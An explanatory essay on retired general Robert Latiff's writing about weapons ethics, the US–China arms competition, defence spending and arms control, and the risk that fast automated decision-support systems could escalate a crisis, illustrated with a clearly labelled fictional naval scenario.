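# Robert Latiff on the US–China Military Technology Race and Arms Control

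## Who Robert Latiff is and what he has written

Robert H. Latiff is a retired US Air Force major general who writes and teaches about the ethics of new weapons. He trained in physics and materials science, commanded nuclear and space-warning units, and later returned to teach at the University of Notre Dame, where he had studied. His two books for general readers, *Future War* (2017) and *Future Peace* (2022), deal with how technology changes the way countries fight wars and decide to start them. He believes that American faith in new weapons feeds an arms race with China and Russia, and that fast, automated systems could turn a crisis into a war nobody intended. He wants the United States to open arms-control talks and set enforceable rules for its own military's use of artificial intelligence.

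### From a nuclear depot to the classroom

Latiff earned all three of his degrees at Notre Dame, finishing his doctorate in 1974, according to Notre Dame Press' *The Fight for More Ethical Technology in “Future Peace”*. *Major General (Ret) Bob Latiff*, a 2026 speaker biography from the University of Colorado Boulder, outlines his military service. He entered the Army as an officer and served in Europe, first in the infantry and then in the Ordnance Corps, which looks after weapons and ammunition. In 1980 he transferred to the Air Force. His later commands included a large aircraft programme office and the operations centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where American and Canadian officers watched for air and missile attack. His last posting was at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

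Latiff returns in print to an experience from early in his career, when he commanded a US Army nuclear weapons depot in Europe in the mid-1970s. He describes it in *Urges to violence* (2022), an excerpt from his second book. His unit stored and maintained many hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for a battlefield, which NATO allies would have used against a Soviet invasion of western Europe. His duty was to release them once he had an authenticated order from the president. He was young and remembers pride in the responsibility, but he also remembers a small shiver of dread each time headquarters gave notice of an incoming coded message, and writes that he "rationalized."

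By 1986 he was working in the Pentagon office of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's programme for a shield against Soviet ballistic missiles. He and his fellow officers spent days on a handful of words for that year's State of the Union speech, in which Reagan was to announce an aircraft that would carry passengers around the world at hypersonic speed (more than five times the speed of sound). The aircraft could also potentially be used to attack satellites or deliver weapons. Its promoters said it could be developed in three years. Ben Rich, an engineer known for his work at Lockheed's Skunk Works, doubted that anyone could build it in fifty, and said that whoever had thought up the speech should be sacked. Latiff tells the story as a criticism of himself, because he had helped to write the kind of boast he now warns about.

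Some three decades after the depot, as a senior officer, Latiff gained rare access to the engineering of modern nuclear weapons and walked through a deeply buried storage site. The cleverness of the devices still awed him, but as he stood among what looked like endless rows and stacks of thermonuclear warheads, each in the megaton class, rationalising their purpose "became infinitely more difficult". He recorded both memories long after the first event, in a book about the seductive power of weapons, so they are better evidence of how he came to understand his career than of what he thought at about 25. They do show that his criticism starts from having felt the attraction himself, first as the young commander of a depot and again as a senior officer studying how the newer warheads worked.

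He retired in 2006 and has worked since then as a technology consultant to companies, universities and the military. In 2010 he began teaching an undergraduate philosophy course at Notre Dame, "The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies". It covered drones, lasers, neuroscience, the enhancement of soldiers' bodies and minds, and autonomous weapons, which, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without further human action. Both books grew out of that course.

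### The main texts

Latiff wrote *Future War: Preparing for the New Global Battlefield* in 2015 and 2016, and Alfred A. Knopf published it in 2017. He examined the weapons covered in the course using just war theory and the laws of armed conflict, and ended by criticising public apathy and urging citizens to get involved. A reviewer in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Future War* found him at ease imagining engineered soldiers and autonomous weapons while criticising the political roots of long-standing defence problems. Sean E. Thompson, an Air Force captain who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thought its exclusive focus on technology and ethics seemed at first to limit its usefulness, but he recommended it to officers who buy weapons and to those who command the people using them.

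On 29 August 2018 Latiff spoke about the book at Southern Methodist University in Texas. One theme, according to an account by the doctoral student Onur Kolcak, was that drones and intelligent weapons had taken over much of the human fighter's role and the public had lost touch with the casualties of war. That theme grew in Latiff's later work. The policy brief that accompanied the visit, *Policy on Advanced Weapons Technologies*, is more conservative than his reputation suggests. In it, Latiff argues that other nations copy American military technology, often improve it and occasionally turn it against the United States, so the government naturally finds it necessary to keep investing to stay a step ahead. He writes that stopping or even slowing that pace would be "ridiculous". Instead, he wants agencies and contractors to be required to study, as part of each development plan, how others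 might misuse an invention and whether it might break the laws of armed conflict. He also wants outside experts in ethics and law to review the work of selected programmes, including secret work.

*Future Peace: Technology, Aggression, and the Rush to War* came out on 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Latiff says he wrote it between 2018 and 2020, a period that includes his 2019–2020 residential fellowship at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study. By then he was focusing on artificial intelligence, particularly its use in command and control (the people, networks and software through which commanders receive information and direct forces) and in decision-support systems (software that analyses information and recommends actions to a human commander). The book also gives a broader account of why leaders, especially American ones, go to war so readily.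 Latiff now criticised arms spending more harshly than he had in the policy brief, telling Notre Dame Press that he hoped to impress on readers the "utter wastefulness" of enormous arms expenditures.

The fourth text is Latiff's *Technology as a Challenge to Peace* (2024), an essay in the philosophy journal *Existenz*. The journal assigned it to its Spring 2022 issue but first published it on 22 February 2024, which is why Latiff could discuss the war in Gaza in it. The essay came out of a session at which four scholars commented on *Future Peace*:

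- Gregory Reichberg objected that the book treated all artificial intelligence as one thing, and asked whether a ban on AI in weapons would follow from its criticisms.
- Patrick Bratton wanted more on how Russia and China see contemporary warfare, and doubted that American restraint would be enough.
- Ryan Jenkins asked whether the many problems in the book were equally serious, or even connected.
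- George Lucas questioned whether any evidence shows that technology makes war more frequent.

Latiff conceded several points and wrote that the comments had in some cases changed his thinking. This short essay is a better guide to his considered position than either book's publicity. In it he says, for example, that a ban on AI in weapons would be neither feasible nor advisable, because such weapons have legitimate uses under proper command. His position is closer to that of the 2018 brief than to that of a disarmament campaigner.

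### From how wars are fought to why they start

Latiff uses the Latin names for two sets of questions that philosophers of war keep separate. *Jus in bello* is justice in how a war is fought, such as whether an attack spares civilians or does harm out of proportion to its military purpose. *Jus ad bellum* is justice in the decision to go to war. A state can meet one standard and fail the other, since an army may fight an unjust war by just means.

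Latiff describes *Future War* as mostly about the first set, and *Future Peace* was mostly about the second. According to the University of Notre Dame, he found that the first book had raised many questions it did not answer, particularly about the justification of war. Its closing appeal to citizens already pointed toward those questions, because citizens have more say over whether their government starts a war than over how a missile finds its target.

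In an exchange with Latiff, Lucas credited precision-guided munitions, bombs and missiles that steer themselves to a target, with dramatic reductions in civilian casualties. Latiff agreed that this was a good ethical outcome but said it had no clear bearing on whether anyone had prevented or stopped a war. He added that more frequent use might offset the gain from accuracy, though he left open whether accuracy encourages use or there are simply more wars. These weapons are an improvement by the standard of *jus in bello*, but they might be harmful by the standard of *jus ad bellum* if leaders find it easier to choose a war that looks clean.

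Latiff's remedies changed as his question did. In 2018 he proposed an ethics review inside weapons programmes. Such a review can catch a device that would break the laws of war, but it can do little about a president who is too confident in a device that passes. Latiff later turned to measures outside the laboratory to address that overconfidence, including education, public attention to the armed forces and talks with rival states. He still called for rules on development and testing.

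### His role at the Bulletin, and what he has said lately

Latiff has also served on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists since October 2019 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Welcoming new board members*, 2019). Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded the publication in 1945. Board members advise the editors, speak for the organisation in public and set the Doomsday Clock each year, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to man-made catastrophe. The Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* lists their duties in full.

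Latiff was still a member of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board on 27 January 2026, when the board moved the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) includes his biography. In June the Bulletin named the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis and the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin to the board, and its announcement, *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and Security Board* (2026), mentions no departures.

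The January statement overlaps with Latiff's interests. In it, the board warned against relying heavily on opaque AI systems in decisions about nuclear weapons, and urged the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI. But the statement is a joint text by a board that also includes climate scientists, physicians and former officials, and nothing in it identifies any one member's contribution. The board also described all three countries as "increasingly aggressive, adversarial, and nationalistic", whereas Latiff directs most of his criticism at his own country.

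In April 2026 he was due to speak on three panels at the Conference on World Affairs, a yearly public event in Boulder, Colorado. "New World, New Arsenal", on 15 April, was about defence technology and the future of conflict. Another panel that day was about the military presence in American cities, and one on 16 April was about the benefits and harms of AI. The University of Colorado Boulder's *78th Annual Conference on World Affairs* (2026) lists the panels and speakers but does not record their remarks. His latest known substantive statement on the arms race is therefore the February 2024 essay, which predates the American plan for the Golden Dome missile shield and the end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces.

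### Four terms

Those two events are useful examples for the vocabulary of the subject.

**Great-power competition** is rivalry among the strongest states, here the United States, China and Russia, for military, economic and technological advantage. It includes contests that don't involve weapons, such as the race to establish the first human settlement on the Moon.

In an **arms race**, rival states build up weapons in response to each other. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own nine months later. Whether today's competition qualifies is partly a matter of judgement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board wrote in the opening of its January statement that the competition had become a "full-blown arms race", citing China's growing stock of warheads and new delivery systems in all three countries. In the more detailed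 nuclear section, the board wrote only that it was "showing signs" of becoming one.

A **security dilemma** arises when one state's defensive steps make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Golden Dome is meant to protect Americans from missiles. A rival that relies on its missiles to deter an American attack may see the shield as a threat to that deterrent and build more missiles, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board expects. Ambition can also drive arms races, as can manufacturers' interest in selling weapons, which Latiff discusses at length.

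**Arms control** means agreed limits on weapons or their use. It includes treaties, shared rules of conduct and confidence-building measures. The New START treaty capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy, and it was about to lapse when the board published its statement. China was never a party to it.

### How much of this concerns China

Very little of Latiff's writing directly addresses the US–China military technology race. The 2018 policy brief does not name China. The published excerpt from *Future Peace* mentions China in passing as an early master of the crossbow, as the world's second-largest military spender in 2019 (261 billion dollars, against 732 billion for the United States), and as one of the enemies that arms-industry lobbyists invoke when they tell Congress the United States is falling behind.

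Two passages go further. In one, from *Future Peace*, which the University of Notre Dame quoted at length, Latiff explains why China and Russia rearmed. He says they watched American forces win easily in the Gulf War of 1991 and invade Iraq with overwhelming force in 2003, and resolved never to let the United States dominate them in that way. They then modernised "while we chased terrorists". This comes close to describing a security dilemma involving China, although Latiff discusses China and Russia together and the wars he mentions were not straightforwardly defensive.

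The other passage is his reply to Bratton in the 2024 essay. Bratton had asked for a wider view of how Beijing and Moscow regard war and AI-equipped weapons. Latiff's answer on Beijing is two sentences long and gives no sources. He writes that China's policy is to prepare for war and that it is modernising its forces "at a blistering rate". He adds that its rhetoric has grown more strident and its conduct in the South China Sea more aggressive, but that it seems "somewhat more nuanced and restrained" than Russia.

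## How belief in new weapons feeds an arms race

Latiff spreads his argument about weapons and arms races across stories, quotations and warnings, and he never lays it out in steps. These four premises are a reconstruction, not his own wording:

1. Leaders and the public overrate new weapons.
2. The arms industry gains from warnings about rivals.
3. American investment in new weapons prompts other countries to match it.
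4. Leaders who trust their weapons are readier to use force.

Premises 1 to 3 would explain why an arms race keeps going. Premise 4 links the race to war, and Latiff's critics have attacked it hardest. Latiff writes mostly about the United States, so much of what the argument implies about China is an extension of what he wrote.

### The appeal of the superweapon

Latiff uses "superweapon" to mean a weapon that people believe gives its owner decisive or unbeatable power. He traces the American appetite for such weapons to the "technological sublime", the historian Perry Miller's phrase for the almost religious rapture that early Americans sometimes showed at new machines. The historian David Nye described the feeling as awe mixed with trepidation. Nye argued that Americans came to measure their culture by its technical achievements, and that pride in those achievements combined with a belief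 in a national mission to become a kind of nationalism.

Latiff applies the idea to weapons by drawing on the philosopher Edmund Burke, who thought terrible things could be a source of the sublime. On this view, a weapon's horror is part of its attraction. Latiff also draws on *War Stars*, H. Bruce Franklin's history of the superweapon in American culture, which describes many stories in which an American invention ends war for good. In one of them, a novel published in 1898, the hero wants the leading nations to hold so much destructive power that nobody would dare question it.

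The hypersonic airplane promoted in 1986 is Latiff's best example, because he himself helped overstate its prospects. Forty years after Reagan's speech, no airline flies passengers at hypersonic speed, so Ben Rich's doubt has proved much more accurate than the promoters' three-year schedule.

Latiff thinks leaders boast about weapons to deter their adversaries and then start to believe their own boasts. The airplane story is good evidence of the boasting but weaker evidence of the belief, since nothing in Latiff's account suggests that Reagan took a risk abroad because he expected to have the aircraft, or that Moscow built anything in response.

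Latiff writes that scientists widely regarded Reagan's proposed missile shield of 1983 as a fantasy, while the public believed in it. Some of its supporters still say it ended the Cold War by convincing the Soviet Union that it could not win. Latiff calls them "zealots", but if they are even partly right, an overrated weapon can help keep the peace when the rival overrates it too.

In the 2024 essay, Latiff gives a plainer reason for the overconfidence. Americans won wars with new technology, from tanks and radar to stealth aircraft, and came to assume that they could always invent whatever they needed to win. Responsible Statecraft's *Hyped China fears are driving a high-tech arms race*, from late 2023, cites wars that should have shaken that assumption. Better sensors and more accurate weapons did not bring the United States victory in Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan, where it faced determined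 irregular fighters on their own ground.

Military establishments can also underrate a new weapon. Ferguson (2026) complains in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that American and European forces clung to expensive crewed ships and aircraft while drones were transforming the war in Ukraine, where they now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. Latiff's premise therefore works better as a warning about a recurring American habit than as a rule about how leaders judge weapons. It also needs a way to tell justified enthusiasm from hype before a war shows which it is, and Latiff doesn't offer one.

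### Profit from warnings

Latiff describes defence trade shows as "arms bazaars" and the industry behind them as a constant source of alarm. Lobbyists meet members of Congress in classified sessions, tell them what foreign governments and companies are developing, and urge them to prepare for a major war with Russia and China. The prospect of war with a military equal favours big, expensive weapons. According to figures Latiff cites, the American defence industry employed over 700 lobbyists and spent 126 million dollars on lobbying in 2018.

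Those numbers are now history, as are his military spending figures for 2019. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose figures Latiff also used, gives these totals for 2025:

| Country | Military spending in 2025 (billion dollars) | Real change from 2024 | Real change from 2016 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | −7.5% | +11% | 3.1% |
| China (estimate) | 336 | +7.4% | +62% | 1.7% |
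| Russia (estimate) | 190 | +5.9% | +96% | 7.5% |

US spending fell mainly because military aid to other countries, above all Ukraine, dropped sharply. SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter quotes SIPRI's Nan Tian as expecting the decline to be "short-lived", because Congress had already approved over a trillion dollars for 2026. The United States still spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025, the same ratio as in the 2019 figures Latiff quoted, though the comparison is rough because SIPRI has since revised its data.

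SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) reports that the hundred largest arms companies took a record 766 billion dollars from arms and military services in 2025, up 7.7 per cent in real terms. Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026) puts the American share at 352 billion. The two fastest-growing companies were Anduril, whose arms revenue rose by 115 per cent, and Palantir, whose arms revenue rose by 67 per cent. Both specialise in AI and were new to the list. Latiff's worry that Silicon Valley would join the older contractors in shaping policy looks well founded.

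It is harder to show that the warnings cause the spending, because some of the threats are real. SIPRI attributes the growth among European arms makers to the war in Ukraine and to rising military budgets across the region. Latiff's argument is about incentives. He recalls a congressional inquiry which found that private arms firms in the First World War era had spread war scares and bribed officials, but he says he isn't accusing today's companies of anything similar.

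The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how incentives and honest error can mix. Many American experts believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pressed for a crash programme. A 1961 intelligence estimate then put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. Latiff describes President Dwight Eisenhower's anger at a trade press that had "conjured up" an ever-larger Soviet threat, and at the officers, lobbyists and congressmen promoting arms purchases. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, reports that Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND research institute, sincerely believed in the gap and later regretted his part in the programme. The Army and Navy had doubts, but officials sidelined them. Since experts like Ellsberg believed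 the warnings, exposing the profit motive would not have been enough to prevent the mistake.

Ferguson's essay poses the same problem today. He argues that the United States is dangerously behind China in drones and must build far more of them, and he discloses investments in Nvidia, six AI venture funds and many AI start-ups. These investments are a reason to check his numbers. He compares an expected Chinese output of 8 to 15 million drones in 2026 with an American plan for 300,000 by 2027, but the Chinese figure covers manufacturers' whole production, while the American figure covers only military drones. The gap in industrial capacity is still enormous.

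### Does American investment drive China's?

Latiff states his claim about imitation most directly in his reply to Patrick Bratton of the US Army War College, where he writes that America's aggressiveness and investments in new weapons frequently prompt others to do the same. He doesn't say there which countries or weapons he means. His only explanation of Chinese rearmament is the passage in *Future Peace* about the shock of American victories in Iraq.

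In the essay, Latiff describes China as arming fast but more restrained than Russia, a judgment more about its conduct than its motives. He writes that Russia seems willing to wage every kind of war, from hybrid warfare to terror strikes on civilians, and to use any weapon, including nuclear ones, without regard to morality. The contrast matters for his argument because a security dilemma could plausibly explain why a state that acts with some restraint arms quickly, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the Russia he describes.

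In October 2021 reports emerged that China had tested a hypersonic missile that went into orbit and circled the globe before re-entering the atmosphere, according to *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, a study of the hypersonic debate. Such a weapon can evade American missile defences and early warning. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called the test a "near Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Members of Congress called for more money for hypersonic weapons.

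The study concludes that the alarm was misplaced. The orbital method was a variation on a Soviet system from the 1960s. Hypersonic weapons are most useful to a state that wants to complete a conquest quickly, because they can destroy air defences and command posts before the defender has time to mobilise. A state defending territory already under attack has less need for surprise and can use large numbers of cheaper missiles. One estimate put the US Army's hypersonic missile at 106 million dollars, against a little over one million for a cruise missile. The United States was reacting to a capability that it had less reason than China to build.

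This episode partly fits Latiff's account. Some arms-control scholars trace the hypersonic race to the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted American and Soviet missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. A country that faces an expanding American shield has an obvious reason to want missiles that can get past it. The Pentagon had also asked for 3.2 billion dollars for hypersonic research in its 2021 budget, well before news of the Chinese test broke. But in October 2021 China was prompting the United States, which Latiff's formula about American investment leaves out, and it has continued to do so. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary *Defense, 2027*, the committee's defence bill for that year includes 9.4 billion dollars for the Golden Dome missile shield, which is meant to stop hypersonic missiles among other threats.

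China also has reasons of its own to arm. The same study finds that hypersonic weapons could greatly improve China's chance of winning a war over Taiwan, because they can penetrate the defences around American aircraft carriers. American power is part of this motive, but China's aim is to control Taiwan rather than to match a technology.

SIPRI's figures also suggest a long-term programme. China's military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, the longest run SIPRI has recorded for any country, and it supports a plan to modernise every part of the armed forces by 2035. In 2025 China's spending rose while America's fell, and its share of GDP was 1.7 per cent, equal to the average for 2016 to 2024. If China were matching American spending year by year, its own spending would probably have risen less steadily. Latiff's explanation could still be right, because a decision made after the Gulf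 War could have set the whole course. But the steady growth suggests that a pause in American spending would not quickly slow China's. Whether Beijing would respond to deliberate American restraint is a separate question for arms control.

Other governments are reacting to China in turn. Taiwan raised its military spending by 14 per cent in 2025 as Chinese forces held larger and more complex drills around the island. Japan raised its spending by 9.7 per cent under a plan that SIPRI links to fears of China and North Korea. The *Responsible Statecraft* article cites an analyst who calls China's strategy "inherently defensive". Even if the analyst is right, China's neighbours are not acting as if they believe it, and a security dilemma can arise without aggressive intent.

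Defenders of high American military spending reject the idea that a lead in weapons is provocative. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion to meet threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and to "deter our adversaries". *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* explains that a weapon that makes one side more likely to win gives the other a reason not to start a war. A precise weapon can also make a threat more believable, since few people expect a government to answer a small border incursion with a nuclear strike. But the study warns that if a weapon gives a large advantage to whoever fires first, both sides have a reason to fire early in a crisis. The effect of a lead therefore depends on the weapon, and neither the committee's appeal to deterrence nor Latiff's suspicion of superweapons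 is enough to judge a particular case.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the competition in military AI is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. That definition requires two rivals to push each other's defence spending above normal levels. A couple of years earlier, Bloomberg had searched the Pentagon's budget and found that AI accounted for about 1 per cent of it. Scharre said a real priority would cost more, and pointed to the Joint Strike Fighter, a crewed aircraft.

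He calls the contest an "adoption competition" because he thinks what matters is which military learns to use AI well. He argues that the United States and China will have roughly the same AI, and that even a year's lead in the laboratory means little to armed forces that are five or ten years behind the frontier in using it.

The spending part of his case has since weakened. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked how many "exquisite weapons and systems" the department would give up for cheap autonomous ones if extra money from Congress did not arrive (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). By October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted 50 billion dollars for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*), nearly 5 per cent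 of the Senate committee's figure for 2027. That sum cannot simply replace Bloomberg's estimate, because it is a request for special funding and many drones contain little AI. Still, it would be hard to argue now that autonomy is not a priority.

Whether total American spending is "above normal" depends on the measure. The Senate committee describes its recommendation as the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history, adjusted for inflation, but also notes that it comes to only 3.22 per cent of GDP, well under the Cold War average. China's defence spending has hardly changed as a share of its GDP. So it is still doubtful that the two countries are in an arms race by Scharre's strict definition.

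The American side is in an arms race on the looser definition, in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced a programme of cheap autonomous weapons in August 2023, she said it would counter the mass of China's forces with "mass of our own". Calling the competition a race has consequences, because people who think they are in a race tend to build up weapons faster. According to the Bulletin's article on the missile gap, this is especially risky with AI, since a government can easily fake progress in software and frighten a rival into an expensive effort to match it. Scharre himself fears a race in speed, which is relevant to the danger of unintended war.

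### From trust in weapons to war

Latiff thinks a costly arms race is also dangerous, because leaders with large stocks of weapons they trust are tempted to use them. His main statistical support is *Democratic Militarism* (2014), by the political scientist Jonathan Caverley, which finds that militaries with more capital behind them behave more aggressively. In a calculation that Latiff calls "somewhat arcane", a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) in average defence spending goes with a fourfold increase in the risk of military aggression. But states that expect to fight also buy more weapons, so causation could run in either direction.

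George Lucas, an ethicist at the US Naval Academy, doubts that new weapons cause wars. Lucas (2024), in *From Future War to Future Peace*, argues that technology changes the character of war, such as how savage it is and who dies, but not how often it happens. In his view, wars have political and economic causes and start when adversaries fail to compromise, not because some "newly-invented gizmo" turns out to have a military use. He says nobody could name a war that people fought because they had built drones or precision-guided weapons.

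Nuclear weapons are his best counter-example. Many people credit the threat of mutual destruction with preventing a third world war, although Lucas notes that conflict moved into proxy wars, insurgencies and terrorism. Hydrogen bombs were too destructive to use, so American planners developed smaller tactical ones for a war in Europe. No one has used those either, and they caused no additional wars. The United States did use the next new weapons, precision-guided ones, in the 1991 Gulf War. But that war began because Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Lucas thinks the new weapons helped end it.

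Latiff replied that he "could not agree more" that wars have political causes. He was not sure he had ever said that technology causes more wars, but if he had, he had sent the wrong message. He wrote that he believes unquestioning faith in new weapons contributes to leaders' decisions to fight, though he conceded that this is hard to prove. The book gives some support to both readings. Jenkins (2024), in *Cheap War and What It Will Do*, quotes its statement that new technologies "make war easier and are making matters worse". Bratton (2024), in *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace*, quotes an opening passage about technology's role in leaders' motives for using force, which is close to the position Latiff now defends.

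Latiff gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who boasted of new missiles that would make Russia unstoppable and said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Latiff suggests that if Putin believed this, it may have influenced his decision to invade Ukraine. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Putin made the remark about AI in September 2017, more than four years before the full-scale invasion. Latiff also says that leaders boast to deter others, so Putin's boasts are poor evidence of what he believed.

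Latiff answered the nuclear example by calling nuclear weapons a special case. That is a reasonable distinction, given what a nuclear war would do, but his depot, the underground warheads and the seduced scientists of the atomic bomb project are among his most vivid illustrations of how weapons captivate people. If nuclear weapons are a special case, these examples can't give his argument much support.

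Bratton draws on the theory of offence and defence, which holds that war becomes more likely when leaders think attacking is easy. In the late 1990s, supporters of a "revolution in military affairs" promised quick, surgical victories through better sensors, stealth and long-range precision weapons. Their critics feared that this promise would lead politicians to use force more often. Bratton regards Latiff's revival of that warning as perhaps the book's most important argument. Yet Bratton, who has taught officers for twenty years, reports that they rarely say future wars will be easy, which according to the theory should make war less likely. This is only one teacher's experience, and elected civilians, not officers, decide whether to go to war, but it suggests that professional soldiers are not the people who most need Latiff's warning.

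Scharre gives reasons why AI could make war either more or less likely. Governments may overestimate what it can do, just as some drivers have trusted automated cars too much, with fatal results. Military strength is also hard to compare when it lies in software. A general can count a rival's tanks, but may be unable to tell whose drone-swarm algorithm is better without fighting, and rivals who disagree about their relative strength are more likely to go to war. But better surveillance makes it harder to mass troops for a surprise attack. He cites the American intelligence that revealed Russia's preparations before it invaded Ukraine. Russia still invaded, so the example is better evidence that surveillance can prevent surprise than that it can prevent war.

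Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, gives the most developed account of how war might become more tempting. He applies the economic principle that people want more of something when it gets cheaper. American wars have become far more expensive, with costs in the trillions, but the government borrows to pay for them, so today's taxpayers hardly notice. A volunteer force of about 1 per cent of the population bears the physical danger. A public that feels neither the expense nor the danger grows indifferent, and politicians risk little by threatening war or starting one.

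War places little burden on citizens mainly because the government borrows to fund it and has ended the draft. Technology lightens the burden further by keeping casualties low. Lucas is closer to Latiff here than his main objection suggests, because he thinks precision weapons and a volunteer force have together insulated citizens from the results of their leaders' policies. Someone who agrees, and who also thinks insulated citizens restrain their leaders less, has largely accepted that technology can affect how often a country fights.

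Jenkins proposes to make the burden of war visible again by having citizens of military age vote on whether to go to war. Only those who voted yes would be liable for the draft. Latiff doubts that this would work any better than an ordinary draft and would prefer service for everyone, though he thinks conscription of any kind is highly unlikely without a direct attack on the United States. He still holds that war becomes more likely when its burden is lighter. His two examples, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, are wars that became too great a burden to continue. Both countries felt that burden only after years of fighting, too late to influence the decision to go to war.

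## How fast, automated systems could start an unintended war

Latiff fears that leaders who trust their weapons too much may choose to fight. He also fears accidental escalation, in which a conflict grows into a war that no leader intended. Bratton considers this second danger the great warning of *Future Peace*.

### From a network to a war

In *Future Peace*, Latiff (2022) calls the American military a "giant armed nervous system", a phrase he took from a 2017 headline on the defence news site Defense One. Its network links sensors, commanders and weapons around the world, so a report from one ship can reach a distant headquarters within seconds. Weapons also now reach farther, and Latiff writes that time frames have shortened dramatically.

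The network collects more information than people can review. Latiff gives the example of drone video, which overwhelms human analysts. Armed forces therefore use decision-support software to filter the information and, increasingly, to recommend a response. A commander who is short of time may accept the recommendation without checking it. Latiff warns that such quick decisions "may crowd out the opportunity for diplomatic efforts or negotiations". Rivals then speed up their own forces for fear of being slower, a race in speed that worries Paul Scharre.

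Latiff describes the result as "a sort of unstable equilibrium". A pencil balanced on its point is in unstable equilibrium because a small nudge will topple it. Similarly, two heavily armed networks might monitor each other for years without conflict until one unexpected event causes a failure that leads to fighting.

Bratton says some people expect commanders in such a fight to receive more information than they can process, while others expect jamming and cyberattacks to cut them off even from their own troops. Latiff thinks the second is more likely. Losing communications would make a crisis harder to end, since leaders who agree to stop must still be able to order their forces to do so.

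A 2008 RAND study, which Bratton quotes, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Escalation is deliberate when a leader crosses the threshold on purpose, such as by ordering a blockade to force a concession. It can also be accidental, as when an autonomous weapon fires on the wrong ship and the other side shoots back.

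Sometimes a person does give the order to fire, but hastily and based on a false picture of events. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, who fired deliberately without meaning to kill airline passengers. According to the RAND study, "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", but this is reassuring only if people have time to judge what they are firing at.

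### An illustration: ten minutes at sea

The following crisis is fictional, and Latiff doesn't work through one like it. Chinese and American ships are facing each other near Taiwan. An American carrier group is 1,000 km from a Chinese missile base when a satellite detects a launch there. The missile is part of an exercise and will fall into empty sea. But software combines the satellite report with an intercepted radio message and recent movements of Chinese missile units, and labels the launch an attack on the carrier. It recommends striking the base before it can fire again.

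A subsonic missile flying at 0.25 km per second takes about 67 minutes to travel 1,000 km. A missile averaging 1.7 km per second, roughly five times the speed of sound, takes just under ten minutes. The crew has less time than that, because the satellite must first detect the launch and report it. The table gives rough judgements of which checks would still be possible.

| Check before striking the base | About 67 minutes | About 10 minutes |
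|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with a second sensor | Yes | Yes, if software does it |
| Have an analyst study the raw data | Yes | Only a glance |
| Send a fighter to identify the missile | Probably | No |
| Consult Washington | Yes | A short call at best |
| Ask Beijing whether the launch was a test | Possibly | No |

If the commander follows the recommendation, Chinese officers will see an unprovoked attack on their mainland, and they may have only minutes to decide how to respond. Each government could then believe the other started the war.

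The shorter flight time does not force this outcome. The crew must decide within ten minutes whether to shoot down the missile, but the commander can delay the strike on the base unless he or she expects to lose the means to carry it out. If the commander waits, the missile falls into the sea and the mistake becomes obvious. The pressure to strike early therefore depends on how vulnerable the commander's forces are as well as how fast the missile is. Ballistic missiles have been this fast for decades, able to cover 1,000 km in about ten minutes.

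### Why small failures spread

Bratton thinks Latiff could have made his case stronger by using "normal accidents" theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed to explain disasters in high-risk technologies. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied it to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The theory depends on two properties of organisations and their machines:

- **Interactive complexity** means that parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers did not anticipate and its operators cannot recognise.
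- **Tight coupling** means that steps follow one another quickly and the system cannot tolerate delay.

Sagan argues that complexity makes unexpected failures inevitable, and that tight coupling makes it very hard to stop them from growing into major accidents.

The naval example is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. The launch, the radio message and the troop movements all come from one harmless exercise, but the software counts them as three separate signs of an attack. The interaction is complex because no designer planned for that combination and the crew cannot see it in the recommendation on the screen. The coupling is tight because the missile's flight leaves no spare time between the report, the recommendation and the order. A slower missile would loosen the coupling even if the software were just as confusing.

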